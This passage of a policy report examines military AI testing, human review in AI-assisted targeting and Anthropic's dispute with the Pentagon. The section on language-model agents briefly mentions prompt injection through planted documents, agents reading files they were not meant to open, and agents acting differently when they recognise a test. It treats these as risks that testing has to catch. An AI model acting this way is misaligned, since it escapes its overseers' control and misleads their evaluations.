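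Strictly, the bound applies only to the version that went through the trials, and retraining produces a new one. In practice, testers can rerun the old trials after a software update and concentrate new ones on whatever changed. Under the 30-day deadline that Hegseth set in January for fielding new commercial models, 3,000 trials would mean 100 a day. Testers could easily run that many automated tests, but not that many trials with troops.

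### Language models and agents

Testing large language models is already an issue for the military. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven system during Operation Epic Fury.

An image classifier that identifies tanks is easy to score because each image has a correct answer. A language model that summarises forty intelligence reports has no single correct answer, and a summary that is accurate in every sentence may still leave out the report that matters. Testers need experienced analysts or a second model to judge the summaries, and they must then measure how often those judges are wrong. If two analysts disagree on a tenth of the summaries, their judgments cannot establish an error rate as low as one in 1,000.

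The range of possible inputs is also much harder to define for a language model than for a tank recogniser, which receives pictures from a known camera. People can ask a language model almost anything, and a small change in wording may change the answer. Because the output of many models is partly random, the same question can produce different answers, so testers must ask it repeatedly. Public exam questions are of limited use because they may have been in the model's training data.

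Agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks in many steps, can also accumulate errors. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 50-step task only about 60 per cent of the time. To complete the task 99 per cent of the time, it could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps. This calculation underestimates the reliability of agents that notice and correct their own mistakes, but overestimates that of an agent that misreads its orders at the start and then carries out the next 49 steps correctly.

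Testers therefore need to try the whole agent, with the databases and permissions it will have in service, in a copy of the network where it can do no harm. They should include documents containing hidden instructions to the model, of the kind an enemy might plant. They also need to check the steps the agent took, since one that produces a correct supply plan might have opened files it should not have read. An agent that can tell a test from a real mission might behave differently in each, so realistic testing matters more for an agent than for a camera.

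Research on how to organise such evidence is further along than public results. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose an assurance framework for the Pentagon that covers generative AI as well as autonomous weapons. It requires developers to support claims about their system with evidence, and oversight continues after deployment. This suits agents better than a single pass mark, because a commander can see which claim fails when the agent gets a new tool or task. The framework does not supply the evidence, and no military has published failure rates for the agents it uses.

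Running 3,000 clean tasks for each of the 60,000 agents on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform would take 180 million tasks. An agent that formats travel claims hardly needs this much testing, so it makes sense to sort agents by the harm they could do and test the dangerous ones rigorously, though the sorting then becomes a safety decision too.

US intelligence agencies are building up their own capacity to examine models. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported in August that the National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, but the agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. Outsiders therefore have only an assurance that someone competent is examining the models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should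 not have to accept high-stakes AI entirely on "institutional faith" instead of evidence they can verify. This objection is stronger for a rival government, which does not trust the agency.

### The Pentagon's independent test office

A military service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon is reluctant to hear that it doesn't work. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge weapons independently, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests. The director reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress. The office mostly oversees the services' own tests and assesses the results.

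The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out how to conduct operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. By September 2025 the department had added two guidebooks for the earlier, developmental phase of testing, one on AI-enabled systems and the other on autonomous systems.

On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, leaving far fewer people to apply it. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, as reported in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). His memorandum estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

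Counts of the earlier civilian staff range from 82 people to 126 authorised posts. The most detailed breakdown, in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), adds up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. By then, cyber assessment was back to nine of its original ten posts, while land warfare had five of its original nineteen.

The office also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. As a rough measure of workload, there were about three programmes per civilian post before the order, nearly six just afterwards and about four by January 2026. This ratio understates the loss of expertise. Staff told GAO that they had been given programmes in fields they did not know, which raised the risk of troops getting weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because the order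 ended a support contract with the institute that managed the data.

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Former senior defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cuts could speed up fielding but risked the loss of independent oversight. None of the published figures separates AI programmes from the rest, so the effect on AI testing has to be inferred. The inference is fairly safe because AI needs more repeated testing than most equipment.

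The 2025 reorganisation also cut the office's budget by almost 80 per cent, according to a letter that members of the two armed services committees sent to Hegseth in August 2026, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The administration's later budget request proposed a cut of about two thirds, according to Liang. Congress had meanwhile passed a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to do the job. It had also asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

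The Pentagon's test office has the least coverage of "middle tier" programmes, which use a shortened route meant for rapid prototypes and quick fielding. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 were on the office's list. Some of the office's staff worry that the services could choose this route to avoid certain tests. GAO reported this concern but did not establish that any service had done so.

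All the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the letter to Hegseth. They were among the few official accounts of how American weapons performed that a foreign government could read. Removing them hides little from a rival that kept copies, and the office has always kept some findings secret because a detailed list of weaknesses can help an enemy.

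### The test methods ordered in June 2026

In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, to submit standard methods for testing AI by 3 October 2026. The order covers "conformity verification" (checks that a system meets a standard) and ways of keeping high-security systems up to standard after deployment. Common methods would help because two agencies can currently both call a model "95 per cent accurate" after tests too different for the figures to be compared.

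No public version of the methods is known as of early December. Officials may still have met the deadline, because the White House told them to submit the methods for review at suitable levels of classification, with publication only "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for a plan, due in September, that should include an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. In October the NSA, NIST and other agencies published advice on how organisations should prepare for and manage AI incidents, but this advice is not a test standard.

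NSPM-11 bars suppliers from changing a system without the government's approval. This should make testing easier, because testers can at least know which version they tested and suppliers cannot replace it without notice.

The British Ministry of Defence does not appear to have published trial counts or failure rates from the tests that JSP 936 requires. NATO's certification standard, which was unfinished in late 2024, would have to be based on agreed tests. An ally that wants to rely on American or British software therefore has to ask for the results privately or repeat the trials.

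### Learning from use

Supporters of faster fielding have a statistical argument as well as a military one. Thousands of soldiers can use a system more often in a week than a test team can in a year, and they use it in real conditions against the actual enemy. They find faults sooner, and engineers can often fix software in days. Supporters conclude that a system fielded early and improved constantly will end up safer than one tested on a range for three years while the war changes.

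GAO also supports learning from use, but in a form that needs testers earlier and more often, which is difficult with fewer of them. In December 2025, it recommended that the Pentagon test in repeated short cycles, with continuing input from users, and involve testers in planning from the start. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not acted on any of them, according to the letter to Hegseth.

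The case for fielding a system early depends on how much harm its errors would do. Suppose a tool makes a serious error once in 200 uses. It would get through 300 trials without a failure 22 per cent of the time, so a modest test programme could easily miss the fault. If troops then used the tool 3,000 times in a month, they would see about 15 errors, and engineers would know the true rate much more precisely. If the tool predicts engine failures, those errors would mean some unnecessary repairs and a few stranded lorries. If it nominates targets, they may mean 15 attacks on the wrong people. Running 3,000 trials on a range would have exposed the same fault without hurting anyone.

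Feedback also works only if people notice the errors. A mechanic soon finds out whether an engine was sound, but the site of an air strike may never be visited. If a force detects only one error in five, 3,000 uses without a reported error give an upper bound of about one failure in 200, whereas 3,000 fully checked trials would give one in 1,000. A force that does not record how often it used the tool cannot calculate a failure rate. The Senate's draft repository of failures and near misses would help with that calculation only if someone also counted the uses that went well.

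"Shadow" use tests software in realistic conditions without risking lives on its errors. The software runs during real missions and records what it would have recommended, while troops use their existing methods and never see the output. Analysts later compare its recommendations with what the troops did. This gives early warning of errors caused by fog, decoys and unfamiliar vehicles. It cannot show how people will behave once they begin to rely on the software, so operator trials, and then limited use on low-risk tasks, have to follow. A force already at war may consider even a few weeks of shadow use too long, and it could be right if its existing method is bad enough.

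Other states have their own reason to prefer testing before fielding, because evidence from use comes only after fighting has started, too late to reassure a neighbour during a crisis. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that uncertainty about how AI weapons perform could even tempt policymakers to seek conflicts in which to test them.

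## Human judgement in AI-assisted targeting

Armed forces that use AI to find targets usually answer doubts about the software by pointing to the person who approves each strike. During the 2026 war on Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said humans would always decide what to shoot and when. Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the person can recognise a bad recommendation and has the time and authority to reject it. Accounts from Gaza and Iran, together with experiments, suggest that a force can still require approval after it has lost most of its value as a safeguard.

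### From sensor to strike

Military doctrines describe targeting in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several of these descriptions into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and choosing how to attack them, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon works only in the attack phase. Decision-support software can contribute to all four, although its use in setting goals is still mostly an aspiration.

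The time available for human judgement varies widely. In American doctrine, staff usually plan "deliberate" targets one to four days ahead, whereas "dynamic" targets appear during an operation and may soon move away.

Suppose a drone films a lorry parked beside a warehouse, and software marks it as a possible missile launcher.

| Step | What the software does | What a person decides | A reason to refuse |
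|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks the lorry in the video | Analyst confirms or corrects the label | The "launcher" is a crane |
| Nomination | Links the lorry to intercepted calls and ranks it against other targets | Intelligence officer proposes it as a target or drops it | The calls came from another vehicle |
| Legal check | Finds the relevant rules and earlier assessments | Lawyer advises whether it is a lawful target | The evidence is too old |
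| Collateral-damage estimate | Estimates the blast area and the number of people nearby | Specialist accepts or corrects the estimate | Families are sheltering in the warehouse |
| Choice of weapon | Ranks aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike | Planner picks one, or none | No available bomb is small enough |
| Approval | Displays the assembled file | Commander weighs military advantage against civilian harm | The harm would be excessive |
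| Strike | Guides the weapon | Pilot or operator attacks or aborts | A bus has pulled up |
| Assessment | Compares images from before and after | Analyst judges what the weapon hit | Too late for this strike, but not for the next |

People have seven chances to stop this attack, but all seven may depend on the analyst's first judgment. If the analyst accepts the wrong label, everyone afterwards reads a file that describes the target as a missile launcher. The lawyer could ask for the original video if there is time, but a commander can usually overrule a lawyer's advice. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* calls for doctrine to specify the points at which a human must intervene. That would keep a hurried commander from skipping those points, but the people reviewing the attack would still have the same information.

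### Rules that stop at the weapon

Directive 3000.09 does not cover the software in the lorry example, because people formally select and engage the target. The rules for autonomous weapons also address a different problem. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks, but the same mistake in decision-support software causes harm only if someone believes the output and acts on it. Limits on a weapon's range, duration and types of target therefore do little to help an analyst decide whether to trust a label. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safeguards for decision support must concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output. Where users approve recommendations passively, the software becomes in effect an autonomous weapon.

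States have also not yet systematically addressed whether such software needs a weapons review. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that they should review software as a "means" of warfare if it is built into a weapon, and as a "method" of warfare if it influences how forces use weapons.

The House committee's proposal to extend the directive would close much of this gap in the United States. As quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, it covers systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force, including target development and the choice of munitions. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this matters because the many specialists on a traditional planning staff check one another, while people can hardly tell how an AI system has weighed the same considerations.

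Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its "Joint Targeting" doctrine in April without publishing it. According to Amoussou's (2026) summary of the report, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, a human operator starts each action under the existing procedures, while under the new version AI would start some steps under a human's supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement.

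Both statements can be true, because software could open a file on the lorry, send a drone back for another look and place the file in a commander's queue without ordering an attack. But a commander who receives a finished file needs a reason to stop, rather than a reason to start searching for a target. Because the doctrine is unpublished, other governments cannot find out which steps the software is allowed to start.

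Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that standards of civilian protection could gradually weaken as forces accept less human judgment and let probabilities replace the qualitative assessments that the law requires. It calls on states to explain in their doctrine how they will prevent this.

### Lavender and the Israeli targeting process

The most detailed allegations of such a drift concern Israel's war in Gaza. In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. The software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for those traits in the rest of the population.

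Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabelled learning". In this method, developers label some people as militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, so the software has no confirmed examples of civilians to learn from. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, might raise a person's score. In a war that displaced most of Gaza's population, many civilians would have done the same. One officer said the training data had included civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives", which would make the software more likely to flag people who communicate like them.

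According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged. They found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved general use of the lists. At its peak the system flagged 37,000 people. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. On days with too few targets, officers lowered the score needed to mark someone as a target.

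The army also used the Gospel, or Habsora, to suggest buildings to attack, and "Where's Daddy?" to alert officers when a marked man entered his family home. The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If so, the army had replaced assessing the proportionality of each strike with a fixed limit on civilian deaths, and commanders lost another chance to refuse a strike.

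Listening for a male voice would also miss the mistake that B. said was most common. It occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) say it is "completely false" that their systems select targets autonomously or are used in breach of international law. They describe Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. Under their procedures, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander must assess each attack individually before deciding whether to strike. They also say that nobody may treat a person's inclusion in the database as sufficient grounds for an attack.

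These accounts conflict on the facts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that fully resolving the conflict would require access to the systems, which outsiders don't have. The officers are anonymous and do not entirely agree with one another. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, ending about when others said the army approved the lists. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools. But it cites a 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which sounds like more than a database.

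The IDF's written procedures also do not rule out what the officers describe, because an analyst who spends 20 seconds on a file can still record an independent examination. Records of how long analysts spent on each file and how many files they rejected would help settle the matter, but the IDF statement does not include these figures.

### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

The 90 per cent figure in the Lavender reports measures precision, the share of flagged people who were affiliated with Hamas. If it had held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 would have had no affiliation. The true number may have been higher, because lowering the threshold flags people on weaker evidence. Affiliation is also broader than the legal grounds for attacking someone, since Hamas employed police officers and civil servants as well as fighters.

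People often mistake such a figure for a measure of how well the software sorts a whole population. Sensitivity and specificity measure that. Sensitivity is the share of combatants that the software flags, and specificity is the share of non-combatants that it does not flag. Software that scores high on both can still produce mostly false alarms when targets are rare, as with the tank-spotting drone.

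An example with invented figures shows how large the effect can be. Among 100,000 people, 1,000 are combatants. A classifier with 90 per cent sensitivity flags 900 of them. With 90 per cent specificity, it also flags 10 per cent of the 99,000 non-combatants, which is 9,900 people. The list has 10,800 names, and only 900 of them, or 8.3 per cent, belong to combatants. In general, if *p* is the share of combatants in the population, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

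precision = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

To reach 90 per cent precision in this population with the same sensitivity, the classifier could wrongly flag only 100 of the 99,000 non-combatants, which would require a specificity of about 99.9 per cent.

Human review can correct much of this, but how much depends on what the reviewers check. The next table continues the invented example, assuming that all the combatants are men and half the wrongly flagged people are women. An "independent check" uses different evidence and also has 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity.

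| Review of the 10,800 names | Combatants left | Non-combatants left | Combatants as share of list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| Remove women | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| One independent check | 810 | 990 | 45% |
| Two independent checks | 729 | 99 | 88% |

Even after two good independent checks, about one name in eight is wrong. The checks also have to draw on separate evidence. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all look at the same phone records, they are likely to repeat the software's mistake, and the share of wrong names will stay close to that in the first row. For its seven chances of refusal to count, a force has to give the people making those decisions different information.

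### Maven in the war on Iran

The American system, Maven, brings most of the targeting process onto one screen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in drone and satellite images. A user can select one, compare the aircraft that could strike it, order the attack and watch the result.

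AI-assisted targeting removes much of the drudgery from analysts' work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the American targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did so with roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000.

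Language models have since increased the number of targets Project Maven can process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the system, told GZERO Media (2026). In Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), reposted from *MIT Technology Review*, an official described how staff could give a chatbot a list of possible targets and ask it to rank them, taking into account where aircraft are. A person would still make the decision, but the ranking would influence which targets that person considers first.

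In the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times the number possible before the system existed. One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in Minab. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes Cooper calling the opening assault nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites senior officials who said that US forces used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

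A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each, because many teams work at once and planners could have examined fixed sites such as air bases long before the war. No public source shows how many of the first day's targets were deliberate and how many were dynamic, so one cannot infer from the total alone that review was careless.

Staffing is a better guide to how much attention each target can get. For example, a single cell of 20 people, each working 12 hours a day, would have 240 hours, or about 14 minutes of one person's time for each of 1,000 targets. That time would have to cover every step from the first label to the damage assessment. At 5,000 targets, they would have less than three minutes per target. Central Command presumably had far more than 20 people on the task. But a force can use each hour it saves on collecting data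 either to check targets more thoroughly or to strike more of them.

CSIS asserts that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence covers speed and staff numbers, not error rates. Manson reports that the process has become so fast that people are less able to cross-check. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics made a similar complaint at a hearing in Washington in September. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how Maven had performed in the war.

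### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine raise the opposite problem, because a person often looks directly at the target and makes a clear decision but can then no longer reverse it.

Enemy jamming or terrain often cuts a drone's radio link near the target, and an ordinary drone then crashes or misses. With terminal guidance, software steers the drone into the vehicle the pilot has already marked. In a 2025 study for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar estimated that such autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Ukrainian units therefore have a strong reason to use it.

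At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If an ambulance stops beside the target vehicle in that time, or the software confuses the vehicle with a similar one, the pilot can do nothing. Soldiers have always accepted a similar risk with artillery shells, which nobody can recall either. The length of this gap in control and how much can change during it matter more. In Operation Spiderweb, operators had chosen the targets and the aircraft were parked, so a short gap carried little risk to bystanders. If Russia's V2U works as Ukrainian intelligence says, it searches by itself for a target that no pilot has looked at.

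Outsiders often cannot tell which of these happened. UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Just Security notes that some analysts interpreted this as a fully autonomous attack, while the manufacturer disputed that description. Governments tend to respond to such uncertainty with suspicion. A retired American general, Ross Coffman, told the reporter Schogol that the United States was not replacing humans with AI but that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were trying to.

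American rules would treat a drone with terminal guidance as closer to an autonomous weapon than Lavender or Maven, because the drone's software completes the attack. Yet the drone's pilot may have seen the target more clearly than an Israeli officer who approved a name from Lavender after 20 seconds. Judging a system only by the autonomy of its final step can therefore overlook the stage where human judgment was weakest.

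### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists were measuring automation bias long before armed forces adopted machine learning. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were accurate.

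For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, many participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

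If knowledge causes this pattern, armed forces that rely on short courses could turn sceptical officers into overconfident ones. However, the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not follow anyone through training, so it cannot show that knowledge is the cause.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested simulated decisions to kill. In two experiments with more than 500 people in total, participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to identify one of the images from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its advice contained no information. When it disagreed, most participants deferred to it and reversed their choice, and their accuracy fell substantially.

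None of these participants faced a court martial, their decisions could not kill anyone, and most had no military training, so professional officers may do better. But officers work under pressures that the experiments left out, such as fatigue, fear for their own troops and superiors who demand more targets. The experiments justify testing real crews and make it unsafe to assume that a person in the loop will catch errors.

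### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Trained crews made similar errors during the invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without waiting for the operator. The shootdowns showed that trust in the system could be misplaced in either mode.

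On 23 March, a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew, the humans in the loop, received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They accepted the classification and approved the attack, which killed both airmen.

On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew's commander ordered the launchers made ready, believing there was still time to decide whether to fire. The system was in auto-fire mode, so it launched.

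A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach made some sense for a system meant to survive heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 the coalition flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Almost everything in the sky was friendly, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone.

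The errors also damaged trust among allied pilots. The day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments warned of a radar lock fired at the source and hit a Patriot radar. If allied pilots can come to fear their own side's air defences within a day, an adversary will need much more than a promise of human supervision to trust such systems.

### Whether AI support can spare civilians

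None of this shows that people do better without software. Tired analysts misread images, and angry ones may not try hard to avoid killing civilians. B. told +972 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Software can also gather facts a planner might miss, such as a clinic's new location or a water main under a road. Blanchard and Bruun cite proposals to use it to map critical infrastructure and improve estimates of civilian harm. The IDF said in a statement to the *Washington Post*, carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had if anything reduced collateral damage.

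The same kind of tool can mislead if its data are poor. The Israeli military monitored the evacuation of northern Gaza by dividing the Strip into 620 blocks and tracking more than a million mobile phones. Human Rights Watch objects that locating phones by cell tower is imprecise and became less reliable once Gaza lost its electricity. Suppose a block had 400 active phones and now has 100, so that three-quarters of the residents appear to have left. If another 100 phones are still there with flat batteries, only half the residents have gone, and a commander who trusts the map will expect only half the deaths that a strike might cause.

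To show that AI support spares civilians, a force would need to compare similar strikes planned with and without it, under the same limits on acceptable civilian harm. It would have to count civilian deaths both per strike and in total, in case the number of strikes rose, using evidence that did not come from the targeting software. The war in Gaza does not allow a clean comparison, because the Israeli army reportedly relaxed its limits on civilian deaths at about the time it began to rely on Lavender's lists.

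An armed force could measure how well human reviewers catch targeting errors. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Evaluators could similarly add files on harmless vehicles to the target nominations in an exercise and count how many the reviewers approve. Repeating this at 50, 500 and 1,000 targets a day would show the pace at which reviewers stop catching them. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends evaluation teams for the American combatant commands, and these teams could run the trials.

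Planted errors would also make ordinary rejection rates easier to interpret. If commanders reject 1 per cent of nominations, the software may be excellent, or the commanders may be approving nominations without checking them. The low rejection rate is reassuring if the same commanders catch 95 of 100 planted errors, but alarming if they catch only ten. A force could share these results with allies without revealing any targets or software. Neither the Israeli nor the American military appears to have published such results.

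## Contracts between armed forces and AI companies

Armed forces buy many of their language models from companies, whose terms may forbid uses that the law and military policy allow. In early 2026 the American company Anthropic refused to drop two such limits from its terms for the Pentagon, which then declared the company a supply chain risk. The lawsuits that followed revealed how little control a supplier keeps over a model once it runs on a classified network.

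### What a supplier can enforce

A supplier can try to limit military use through its contract, the model itself, monitoring software, its own staff, or a threat to stop supplying.

| Means | What it can do on a classified network | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use policy | Gives the supplier grounds to object or end the contract if it learns of a breach | Detect or block a breach |
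| Training | Makes the model refuse some requests wherever it runs | Recognise a forbidden use when the request looks ordinary |
| Monitoring software | Flags or blocks requests, if the customer allows it | Alert the supplier, if the customer keeps the results |
| On-site staff | Advise users and question uses they are shown | See work they are not cleared for, or discuss secrets outside |
| Ending service | Withholds support and future versions | Switch off a copy that the customer already runs |

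Anthropic supplies national security customers with a version of its model Claude called Claude Gov. According to undisputed evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or access, alter or shut down a model after deployment. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, but Claude Gov's monitor only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot read. Anthropic therefore relies entirely on the Pentagon's promise to follow its use policy.

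Training is the only safeguard that stays in the model wherever it is deployed. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, notes that Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Training works best when the request itself is clearly dangerous. If an analyst asks a model to list the vehicles in a drone image with their coordinates, the model may have no way to tell whether the answer will go onto a map or straight to an armed drone.

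Company staff with security clearances could learn more about such uses, but they would see only what the customer shows them, and secrecy rules would stop them from making most of it public. They are better placed to prevent honest mistakes than to stop a customer from deliberately breaking the terms.

A supplier may not be free to leave when it wants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic, he announced that it would keep providing its services for up to six months, and President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time.

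### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025, mostly through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms therefore reached the Pentagon partly through its contractors. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office also gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then the company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

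The terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", and the Pentagon had not treated either restriction as a security risk.

That changed in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace all restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January, Hegseth's AI strategy required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

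Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts for three months. Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. He described this as an "approval role" in operations. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its use policy. Anthropic presumably offered exceptions to make the terms more flexible. For a commander, though, an exception that depends on reaching the company in real time could be worse than a clear prohibition, because the commander can't plan on getting it.

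The Pentagon's other complaint arose after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a real operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses press reports in the court record to identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and before the Pentagon acted, Amodei told it that the company did not object to this use of Claude. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

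### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel production for national defence. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and indispensable.

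Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, a ban that would have covered work unrelated to defence.

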